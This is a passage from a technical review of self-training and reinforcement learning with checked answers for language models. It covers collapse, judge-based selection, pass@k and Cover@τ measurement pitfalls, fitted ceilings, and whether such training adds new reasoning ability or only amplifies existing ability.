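The variety of the generated text had no consistent link to how well the models scored. Its quality seemed to matter more. When GPT-4o compared samples of the 7B model's unprompted text with text from the original corpus, it picked the original 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third.

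They also tried a simple selection method. The 7B model wrote three times as much text as needed, and they kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. None of the three choices beat the starting average of 59.9. Keeping the text with the lowest perplexity is similar to sharpening, but a fluent paragraph can be likely without teaching the model anything.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that naive self-training inherently leads to decline, and that successful loops work because the way people design them brings in outside intelligence. Their results support the first claim for models of this size. They didn't test the second, which would require removing a successful loop's prompts, problems and judge one at a time. The second claim also doesn't specify how much outside help a loop needs, and the loop that trained a model on its own majority answers needed little more than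 a set of questions.

### Selection as a substitute for human data

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* that selecting the better model-written data can prevent collapse. They summarize their advice as "verification is all you need", though they also study when selection works.

An invented example shows why those conditions matter. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and that imperfect copying turns 5% of the right answers in the training data into wrong ones in each round. Now add a judge that accepts right answers twice as often as wrong ones:

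| Round | Accuracy without a judge | Accuracy with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 57% | 71% |
| 2 | 54% | 79% |
| 3 | 51% | 84% |
| 4 | 49% | 87% |
| Limit | 0% | 90% |

If p is the accuracy before a round, selection raises it to 2p / (1 + p) and copying multiplies the result by 0.95. The two effects balance at 90%, so accuracy moves toward that level wherever the model starts. A model that began at 60% ends up well above the accuracy of its original data, which none of the loops without a judge or fresh human data could do. A model that began at 95% would fall to 90%. The judge stops it from falling further, but keeping the original data would help more.

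If the judge accepts right answers less than about 1.05 times as often as wrong ones, selection can't make up for the copying errors, and accuracy falls to zero. The example also assumes that the judge catches every kind of error equally often, which real judges don't.

Selection can't replace everything that human data provides, because a judge that discards bad text can't bring back a rare word or method the model has stopped producing. This is consistent with the experiments in which Mistral-7B's answers became less varied even though every label was correct. STaR and ReST-EM are partly protected from this loss because they fine-tune the original model in every round. The original weights still contain what the model learned from human data, even if the latest model's outputs no longer show it.

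A judge also cannot supply facts that the model lacks. This is probably why Zhong and colleagues' model learned less about medicine from its own selected solutions than from DeepSeek-R1's.

Developers can also use selection to remove model-written text from the training data. Turgeman and Tirer cite work in which detecting such text greatly reduced collapse, but they say nobody can yet detect it reliably. People already do some selection when they choose which model outputs to edit and publish. Wang and colleagues leave this out of their theory and say it could make contamination better or worse, since people don't always choose the most accurate text to publish.

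## How a ceiling is measured, and how measurements mislead

Researchers compare answers sampled before and after training to show that a loop has stopped improving a model or has taken it past its starting point. Both sets of answers vary by chance. If a comparison ignores this variation, a model that has had no further training can seem to have learned to solve new problems, and a loop can seem to have stopped improving the model when it hasn't.

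Suppose a model scores 18% on a test of 60 problems. With one answer per problem, the standard error is about 5 points, enough to hide a gain of two points per round. With 128 answers per problem, it falls below half a point, but it reflects only the randomness in sampling answers, not differences between training runs. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the same vote-based loop three times with the same data, and accuracy changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. A researcher who did only one of these runs could have concluded that the loop worked, did harm or stalled.

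### What pass@k can establish

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model solves new problems or solves old ones more often. To tell these apart, researchers mostly use the pass@k formula given earlier, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where c of n samples are correct. If 2 of 128 answers are right, pass@32 is 1 − (96 × 95) / (128 × 127), or 44%. Putting the observed success rate of 2/128 into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)³² gives 40%, and its estimates are too low on average. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) notes that the first formula is unbiased, so its errors cancel over many repetitions, but the estimate for a single problem can still be wrong. When k equals n, that estimate can only be 0 or 1.

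A model that fails a problem 128 times may still be able to solve it. If its true success rate is 1%, it has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts and a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in another 128. So if a researcher tests an unchanged model twice on problems with this success rate, about a fifth of them will look newly learned and another fifth will look forgotten. With 95% confidence, 128 failures show only that the success rate is below 2.3%, and 1,024 failures show only that it is below about 0.3%.

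The same problem affects claims about new solution methods. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's solutions before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. After training, 12.7% of solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 solutions to the same question. But a strategy that the starting model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being missing from 16 samples, so some of these strategies may not be new.

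*The Flexibility Trap* treats pass@k as an upper bound on what reinforcement learning can achieve, because training can only reward right answers that the model samples. That claim is too strong if practice on some problems helps with others. In the addition runs with STaR, for example, the model could learn longer sums once it was good at shorter ones.

### Lucky guesses at large k

A larger k makes it more likely that a lucky guess will be correct. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. The model solved every question when given 8,192 attempts at each. This perfect score is not evidence of reasoning, because guessing at random among 30 values would find the right answer within 128 attempts 98.7% of the time.

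One proposed measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of a model's answers are right. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first model covers all the problems at τ = 0.2 and none at τ = 0.8, while the second covers half at either threshold.

Dragoi and colleagues also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1,024, about 95% of the weight falls on τ below 0.3%, so pass@k mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds.

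Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves at least a fraction τ of the time. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the starting model scored 14.9% at τ = 0.2 and 1.1% at τ = 0.8. After reinforcement learning with group-relative rewards, it scored 22.7% and 12.0%. The trained model was clearly more useful, but Cover@τ can't show whether it learned to solve problems that the starting model couldn't. A problem whose success rate rises from 5% to 50% counts as newly covered at τ = 0.2, even though the starting model could already solve it some of the time.

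Another remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses pass@k to compare models before and after training, and adds a manual check of some solutions to rule out lucky guesses. Checking thousands of solutions by hand takes too long, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to check them. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the written reasoning are right. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was better after reinforcement learning than before at every k tested, up to 1,024.

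This reduces the credit for guessing but makes the result depend on another judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, but even rare mistakes matter when k is large. If a model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning in 100 of 1,024 attempts, and the judge wrongly approves 1% of such solutions, there is a 63% chance that it will approve at least one and the problem will count as solved.

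### An untrained model that seemed to improve

Xu and colleagues measured how much improvement a standard evaluation shows without further training by running an unmodified copy of Qwen3-8B through the same evaluation as several trained versions. On AIME competition problems, the copy failed 25 problems in all of its first 128 attempts at each. In a second set of 128 attempts, it solved 7 of those 25, which the usual method would count as a 28% rate of expansion into new problems.

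Each of the seven gains came from a single right answer, so requiring at least two removed them all. But Xu and colleagues also had 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model, which allowed 110 before-and-after comparisons. Across those, the average false rate was 17.6% when they required one right answer, still 5.8% with two, and close to zero only with five.

They therefore replaced the cut-off with a statistical test. For each problem, they pooled the untrained model's 1,408 answers and compared them with 128 answers from the trained model. They used Fisher's exact test to calculate the probability of at least that many right answers from the trained model if the success rate had not changed. If the untrained model has never succeeded, one success by the trained model has a probability of 8.3%, which is too high to count as an improvement, while two have a probability of 0.7%. They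 also corrected for testing 60 problems at once. When Xu and colleagues treated each evaluation of the untrained model in turn as the "trained" one, this method found no improvement in any of them.

They then compared loops that differed mainly in where the training solutions came from. Each loop ran for three rounds of 256 problems and used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training only a small set of added weights. In the self-training loops, the model learned from its own solutions, selected by a vote or by an answer key. For comparison, they also trained the model on solutions from the larger gpt-oss-120b, selected by the same answer key. Another loop used the vote as a reward for reinforcement learning.

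The test set was the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. The last three columns give the number of problems on which the success rate rose significantly, grouped by how often the untrained model had solved them in 1,408 attempts:

| Training | Accuracy change (points) | Never solved (10 problems) | Solved 1–5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, run 1 | +3.3 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
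| Vote, run 2 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Vote, run 3 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Answer key | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Vote as reward | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Distillation, run 1 | +13.0 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
| Distillation, run 2 | +14.7 | 4 | 7 | 26 |
| Distillation, run 3 | +15.8 | 2 | 6 | 25 |

On the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times, distillation improved 8 to 11 per run and self-training improved 0 to 2. Distillation helped more everywhere, but its advantage on these rarely solved problems was larger than its overall gain would predict. The measured advantage may be an understatement, because the evaluation cut off 36 to 46% of the distilled models' solutions for being too long.

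The result for the ten problems that the untrained model never solved is inconclusive. Over all runs, distillation improved five of them and self-training improved two, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper also states that no self-training run produced more than one right answer in 128 on any of these ten. That doesn't fit the two improvements in its table, since one right answer isn't enough to pass the test for improvement.

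In this experiment, this kind of self-training did little for problems at the edge of what the model could solve, while a stronger model's solutions helped a lot. The experiment is too limited to show that self-training can never extend what a model can solve, because training lasted only about 270 steps, every loop started from the same model, and the main result rests on 22 problems.

### Losses behind a rising average

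Xu and colleagues looked for losses on 1,163 MATH problems, chosen because the model solved many of them about half the time. A problem counted as solved at the start if at least half the model's answers were right. It counted as lost if that share later fell below 41% and didn't climb back to 59%.

The model trained on solutions selected by the answer key lost 106 problems, and the model trained on solutions selected by the vote lost 88. The untrained model, evaluated the same number of times, typically lost 8. The answer-key model's average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points, so average accuracy can rise even when a model loses many problems.

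But a problem can count as "lost" here even if the model can still solve it. One whose success rate falls from 60% to 35% is counted, although the model would almost certainly solve it within ten attempts. Still, more than half of the drops were too large to be noise, since they exceeded 23.4 points, the largest change in any comparison of the untrained model with itself. The problems also came from the borderline of the model's ability, so the results don't predict how much it would lose on an ordinary mix.

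Some common shortcuts give much worse measurements. With one greedy answer per problem, the untrained model seemed to lose 9 of 200 MATH-500 problems and gain 6. Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but servers process requests in batches, which can cause small numerical differences that change a token. In a separate test, sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

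A fixed limit on answer length was just as misleading. Distillation was the most effective kind of training, but it looked the most destructive because the share of answers cut off by the limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% afterward.

The vote can't show whether a loop is working either. In one of the reinforcement learning runs, the vote's accuracy on the training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between two rounds. Over the same period, the share of test answers cut off by the length limit rose from 47% to 96%, because the model had begun to repeat itself endlessly.

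### Testing only on problems the starting model failed

Many starting models can solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 within 1,024 attempts, so these tests contain few problems that could show whether training lets a model solve what it couldn't before. For *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) therefore built a test from problems that the starting models had failed to solve.

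The test problems came from a pool of 53,682 competition-style problems. The first filter kept those with answers that a program could check reliably, and the second dropped every problem that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved within 16 attempts. A random sample of the rest then went through a check for faulty answer keys. A problem stayed only if at least one of two stronger models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini, reached the listed answer. Each of 21 smaller models then made 1,024 attempts at every remaining problem. There were 181 problems on which at least one of these models failed every attempt, including 41 on which all 11 of the models classed as starting models did.

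The problems are not especially hard for people. GPT-5 rated their difficulty on a scale meant to match human judgment, and the median was 4 out of 10.

If R_before and R_after are the sets of problems a model solves within k attempts before and after training, and D is the whole test, then

expansion rate = (number of problems in R_after but not in R_before) / (number of problems in D)

Reversing the subtraction gives the shrinkage rate. Both are useful because gains and losses can cancel in an average. On MATH-Beyond, each trained model faces only the problems that its own starting model failed, so R_before is empty and the expansion rate is simply the trained model's pass@1024:

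| Trained model | Training | Problems its starting model failed | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| Nemotron 1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| Nemotron 1.5B, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

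Version 2 of the Nemotron model trained for longer than version 1, but solved only two more problems. Skywork-OR1's training encouraged more varied answers, which may explain its higher rate. Mayilvahanan and colleagues warn that the models in the distillation comparison also differ in other ways. The comparison still shows that a small model can learn to solve most of these problems when given suitable examples.

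They count every solved problem as a genuine expansion, but the experiment by Xu and colleagues shows why that may be wrong. If a starting model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, which would put the problem on the test. Without any training, it would then have a 64% chance of solving the problem in another 1,024 attempts. This effect is probably too small to explain the results for distillation. The rates of 5 to 10% are harder to interpret without a second run of the starting models on the same problems.

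Faulty checkers can also inflate the expansion rate. If a checker rejects a starting model's correct answers because of their format, training that changes the format will look like new ability. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found seven such faults in widely used checkers. Some checkers read only the first of several boxed answers, and others reject "5, 3, 4" when the key lists "3, 4, 5" and the order doesn't matter. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping only whole-number answers and removing multiple-choice questions.

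*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the starting model solves them, then looks for those it stops solving after reinforcement learning. It predicts that these will mostly be borderline problems, because training can commit to a wrong approach before the model samples a rare right one. An unchanged model's results also vary most on borderline problems, so any test of this prediction needs a copy of the starting model, without the reinforcement learning, for comparison.

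### Ceilings read off a fitted curve

Training a model until it stops improving can be very expensive, so researchers also estimate ceilings by fitting a curve to the early part of a run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with automatic checkers. They used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Their curve is

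R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the average accuracy after training with compute C, measured on 1,000 problems held out from the training collection. R₀ is the starting accuracy, and A is the level the curve approaches as C grows. The model has made half its total gain when C = C_mid, and B controls how steeply accuracy rises around that point. For ScaleRL, the recommended recipe, the fit gave A = 0.61, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. On this curve, the model makes 90% of its total gain in the first 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% in the first 16,000.

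Unlike Sun and colleagues, Khatri and colleagues tested whether their curves could predict later results. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours.

The fitted ceiling A applies only to one model, one set of training problems and one recipe. It moved when any of several settings changed:

| Setting | Fitted ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
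|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batch size 512 instead of 768 | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Longer answers allowed | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02, so the difference between the two smallest batch sizes is too small to be meaningful. The larger batch reached a higher level but took much longer. At 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard recipe would have made 79% of its total gain and the large-batch recipe 21%. A developer who compared them at that point would have chosen the recipe with the lower ceiling.

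Sometimes a ceiling comes from an engineering fault. In an earlier version of the ScaleRL recipe, computing the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, so the limit at 0.52 did not come from what the model had learned from its original data. With the full recipe, the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

The estimated ceiling also depends on the choice of curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, A − D / C^B (where D is a constant), to results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours of their longest run, and it predicted a ceiling of 1.0. When they left out results from before 5,000 hours, it predicted 0.74. Their own curve gave 0.645 both times and matched the later results. But their curve always levels off, and they searched only for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so no run could have produced an estimate above 0.80.

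A year later, Cheng and colleagues tested this curve against a straight line in which accuracy rises by the same amount each time computing doubles. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both fitted almost perfectly and often looked nearly identical. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computing. The run on mathematics problems followed the straight line more closely than the curve, but the run on mathematics and programming problems levelled off, so the line overestimated its accuracy.

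The straight line can't hold forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. But the early results gave no good reason to expect one run to level off before the other. The forecasts were also much less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics. A good fit to early results is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling, much weaker than a forecast that later results confirm.

Even an accurate A is a ceiling only on average accuracy, so a model could stay at 61% while learning to solve some new problems and losing the ability to solve others. A model may also still be improving after its scores on one test level off. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising early, while accuracy on the held-out problems was still improving.

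### When the training problems are too easy

Learning can also stop when the model solves all its training problems, because group-relative rewards then give no signal. Khatri and colleagues found that the fitted ceiling rose when they permanently dropped problems the model solved at least 90% of the time.

Those easy problems can still be useful with a different training signal. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base only on problems that it had solved in all eight attempts. They ranked the correct solutions by quality. In one version, the model compared pairs of solutions. In another, solutions ranked higher if the model had been less uncertain, on average, about each next token when writing them. Training then made the higher-ranked solutions more likely than the lower-ranked ones.

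The first experiment used long sums of six to ten numbers, each six to ten digits long. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions raised the model's accuracy from 10.6% to 19.4%, while training on solutions ranked by uncertainty raised it to 29.3%. When the training sums were shorter than the test sums, the ranked solutions still raised accuracy to 22.4%. With group-relative rewards for correct answers, the model would have learned little or nothing from these problems, and its developers might have concluded that it had reached its limit.

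Gains were smaller on school mathematics. The model started at 67.8% on GSM8K and reached at most 71.2% with uncertainty ranking. Ranking by a larger model raised accuracy to 75.5%, but that brought in outside information. When the model ranked its own solutions by comparing them, accuracy rose to 69.3% with one training method and fell to 55.4% with another. Its rankings had a slight negative correlation with the larger model's, so a poor judge of quality could do harm even when all the solutions had correct answers.

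A model can get eight right answers out of eight without having mastered a problem, and it can fail 128 times on a problem it is able to solve. A model that succeeds 90% of the time gets eight out of eight 43% of the time, so some of the "saturated" problems were probably ones the model still sometimes got wrong. This may account for part of the improvement.

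## Whether training on checked answers adds ability or only brings it out

An exact checker makes no mistakes about final answers, so any limit must come from the starting model, the problems or the training method. Researchers disagree about what such training can achieve. Some see only amplification, in which the model more often gives right answers it could already find by sampling many times. Others report acquisition, in which it learns to solve problems it couldn't solve before, even with many attempts. So far the experiments show mostly amplification, and trained models often lose the ability to solve some problems that their starting models could solve with many attempts. On a few kinds of puzzle, though, trained models still solve more than their starting models, even after thousands of extra attempts.

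### Ahead with one attempt, behind with hundreds

The best-known case that training only brings out existing ability comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning in which answer keys or unit tests checked the answers. The tasks were mathematics (with Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B), programming, and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a quantitative test set, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version.

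In a controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and also tested it on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

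In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on new problems rose by 15 points and pass@256 fell by less than 1. In the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. With 128 problems per step, the full run went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, so much of the later drop in pass@256 may come from training too long on too few problems.

The starting model didn't always solve more problems at large k, either. Yue and colleagues trained the same starting model separately with each of six algorithms. With 256 attempts per problem, three of the six trained models solved slightly more of the new problems than the starting model did. All six solved slightly more of MATH-500 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2% for the starting model).

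Which problems the models solved is better evidence that training only brings out existing ability. On AIME 2024, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of 30 problems, and its starting model solved all of those plus four more. On a stretch of 51 programming problems, another trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 23, including 19 of those 20. The starting models' successes don't seem to be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read one starting model's correct solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found sound reasoning for 24 of them.

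They also argue that the trained model's solutions are already among those the starting model would write, because the starting model gives them a low perplexity (a high average probability per token). But they checked this on only two problems, and because perplexity is an average, it can stay low even when a few important tokens are very unlikely. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the starting model gives ten of them a probability of one in a thousand instead of near certainty. The perplexity rises by only about 7%, but the whole solution becomes 10³⁰ times less likely.

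*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) suggests that a few such choices do matter. Sharpening the starting model's own distribution did not consistently recover the trained model's gain on AIME problems. When the starting model wrote solutions with a small share of its tokens replaced by those the trained model would choose, the mixture had a higher pass@256 than the trained model. Much of the lost variety may therefore come from changes that training didn't need to make. On AIME, for example, the trained model opened its 16 responses to a problem in 3.2 different ways on average, compared with 15.6 for the starting model.

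### What reweighting can do in theory

A language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so no correct answer is strictly impossible for it, but some may be too unlikely to turn up. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) call a problem accessible if one attempt succeeds with a probability above some threshold ε.

They then work out what ideal training with a perfect checker would do to a single problem. Let c be the starting model's total probability of a right answer. If training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, and the total becomes

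new success rate = e^β · c / (1 − c + e^β · c)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If c is 0.001 and e^β is 1,000, the success rate rises to 50%. A right answer that was a thousand times rarer than another stays a thousand times rarer, so this kind of training doesn't favour new methods. But it never lowers a success rate, which means that pass@k can't fall for any k.

The losses in real experiments must therefore come from differences between real training and the ideal. For example, real training uses only a few samples. If c is 0.001 and the model writes 16 solutions, the chance that any of them is right is only 1.6%, so the problem usually gives no signal. Training on other problems also changes the same weights, which can make the rare right answer even rarer.

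*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* tests a remedy based on this explanation. The method trains normally on problems that the starting model solves often enough, and keeps the model close to its original distribution on the rest. In a study of 3,000 problems, models given ordinary training stopped solving problems that the starting model solved only rarely, while the new method preserved those rare correct solutions. So at least some of the loss comes from the ordinary training method, although preserving old solutions doesn't by itself add new ones.

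### Counting gains and losses problem by problem

Wu and colleagues compared six trained models with their starting models on mathematics, science, programming, factual questions and logic. They gave each model between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per problem, depending on the test, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded:

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
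| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

*Phantom Gains* showed that an unchanged model also appears to gain and lose borderline problems between two tests. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could easily explain 16 gains against 23 losses, but not 36 against 163.

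The losses also depend on how the model learns. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of problems, once with reinforcement learning and once by fine-tuning on worked solutions. On Minerva, the starting model solved 63.2% of the problems when allowed 256 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 55.2%, and fine-tuning raised it to 66.9%. With a single attempt, reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning, at 40.8% against 36.0%. Worked solutions can contain information that an answer key doesn't, so this comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning on a model's own solutions would also widen the range of problems it can solve.

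### ProRL and the problems it solved from zero

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), published by Liu, Diao and colleagues in 2025, is the main experimental evidence that training on checked answers adds ability. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's solutions, and trained it for thousands of steps on varied tasks, including puzzles about graphs, geometry and games.

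Long runs of reinforcement learning often stall because the model settles on a few ways of answering. To counter this, ProRL penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, which keeps training stable, and periodically replaces the reference with the current model so that learning can continue. It also avoids problems where the model's attempts all succeed or all fail.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, summarises the main claims. ProRL raised pass@k at every k tested and solved some problems on which the starting model never succeeded. It also solved graph-colouring problems larger than those it had trained on. (In graph colouring, connected points must get different colours.)

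Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's eight researchers, retested these claims with far more attempts. They also corrected for differences in format. ProRL had trained on this collection of puzzles and knew the expected form of the answers, whereas the starting model often wrote right answers that the checker rejected. These are the shares of problems solved:

| Puzzle | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts | Starting model, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
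|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| One-dimensional grids | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Boxnet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

A model that solves no problems in a few attempts may still solve them with more, so a higher score after training doesn't necessarily show a new ability. On the dice puzzles, with four attempts per problem, the starting model solved none and ProRL solved 82%, but with 8,192 attempts both solved everything. On graph colouring with 20 points, the starting model also began at zero and had nearly caught up with ProRL by 4,096 attempts.

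The best evidence that training adds ability comes from Boxnet, a task in which the answer is a structured list. ProRL led the starting model by about 15 points at both 2,048 and 16,384 attempts. If the starting model kept gaining about two points with each doubling, it would need more than a million attempts to reach ProRL's level. It would then still be able to solve the problems, but so rarely that no developer could rely on it.

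### Combining skills the model already has

Training that only makes familiar steps more reliable can still let a model solve problems that were far beyond its reach. Suppose a problem has 20 steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. If its errors are independent, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy per step to 90%, it solves the problem 12% of the time. Training has only amplified the model's existing ability at each step, but the model goes from almost never solving the problem within 1,024 attempts to almost always doing so. Wu and colleagues suggest that something like this could explain ProRL's lasting gains on graph colouring, grids and Boxnet.

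Learning to combine skills at all would be a larger change. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, argues that reinforcement learning can teach this to a model that already has the separate skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses the functions from that paper, each of which changes a string of text in a fixed way. Its prompts name the functions but don't define them, so the model has to know what each one does before it can apply one to the result of another.

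*Select and Improve* (2026) describes its result as in tension with this. It used chains of arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems greatly improved a model that had first seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, the model didn't improve, even though it could solve each problem separately.

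Other work suggests that transfer from single skills is even harder. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on individual mathematical skills often brought accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the models mostly failed when a problem required two of them together. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on individual skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, though training on the combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

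Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, trained on combined tasks and got a more positive result. They wrote biographies of invented people, so the facts could not have appeared in the pretraining data. Some questions required facts learned during fine-tuning, others required facts given in the prompt, and the combined questions required both. For example, a prompt might name a newspaper's chief editor and ask for the job of the editor's business partner, whose identity the model had to recall from fine-tuning.

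Researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen-2.5-1.5B on separate skills and another on questions that combined them. The first correctly answered 35% of combined questions that followed a familiar pattern and 24% of those involving a kind of relationship absent from the training questions. The second correctly answered 90% and 18%. Reinforcement learning on combined questions then greatly improved the first model, including on the unfamiliar relationships, but barely improved the second.

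These findings may be compatible, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. OMEGA's models trained on single skills, so they were never rewarded for combining two. In *Select and Improve*, the model without two-part examples may almost never have completed a longer chain. Cheng and colleagues' model already answered a quarter to a third of the combined questions, so it had many successes to learn from. But it is also plausible that training only amplified an ability this model already had, since it already succeeded 24% of the time on average. Cheng and colleagues reject that reading and cite a pass@k analysis in support.

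### A small test with an exact interpreter

Strozzi tested a self-training loop without a larger model. The tasks resemble the spreadsheet feature that works out an edit from a few examples. Each task begins with a random program in a small language for transforming text. The program runs on made-up names, dates and email addresses, and the model sees two of the resulting input-output pairs. The model must then write a program that also works on pairs it hasn't seen.

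An interpreter runs the model's program and compares the outputs exactly. A wrong program could pass by luck, but random programs matched a task's visible examples only 0.5% of the time.

The starting model was a version of Qwen3-4B that had already learned the language from programs with up to three parts. In each round, it attempted new tasks, and the loop kept only the programs that worked on the unseen pairs. Fine-tuning on that round's programs then produced the next model. The easy test used programs with up to three parts and the hard test programs with up to four, with 200 tasks in each:

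| Test | Attempts | Starting model | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easy | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Hard | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

Strozzi repeated the training four times. At 64 attempts, the starting model solved 6 to 15 more tasks than the trained model on both tests in every run. At eight attempts, the gain from training, averaged over the four runs, fell from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on the easy test, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the hard one.

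The paper's main chart compares the trained model's eight attempts with the starting model's 64. This is a poor test because a model that had learned many new tasks could still score lower with an eighth of the attempts. The comparison at 64 attempts each is fairer and supports the same conclusion. But it gives only totals, so the trained model may have learned to solve some new tasks while losing the ability to solve more of the old ones.

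Strozzi also objects to treating a rise from zero as proof of a new ability. Some types of task looked impossible for the starting model because it had solved none of the three to five examples in the test. On larger samples of the same types, it solved 5 to 38% of the tasks. A model that solves 20% of tasks of a given type will fail all five tasks in a sample about a third of the time.

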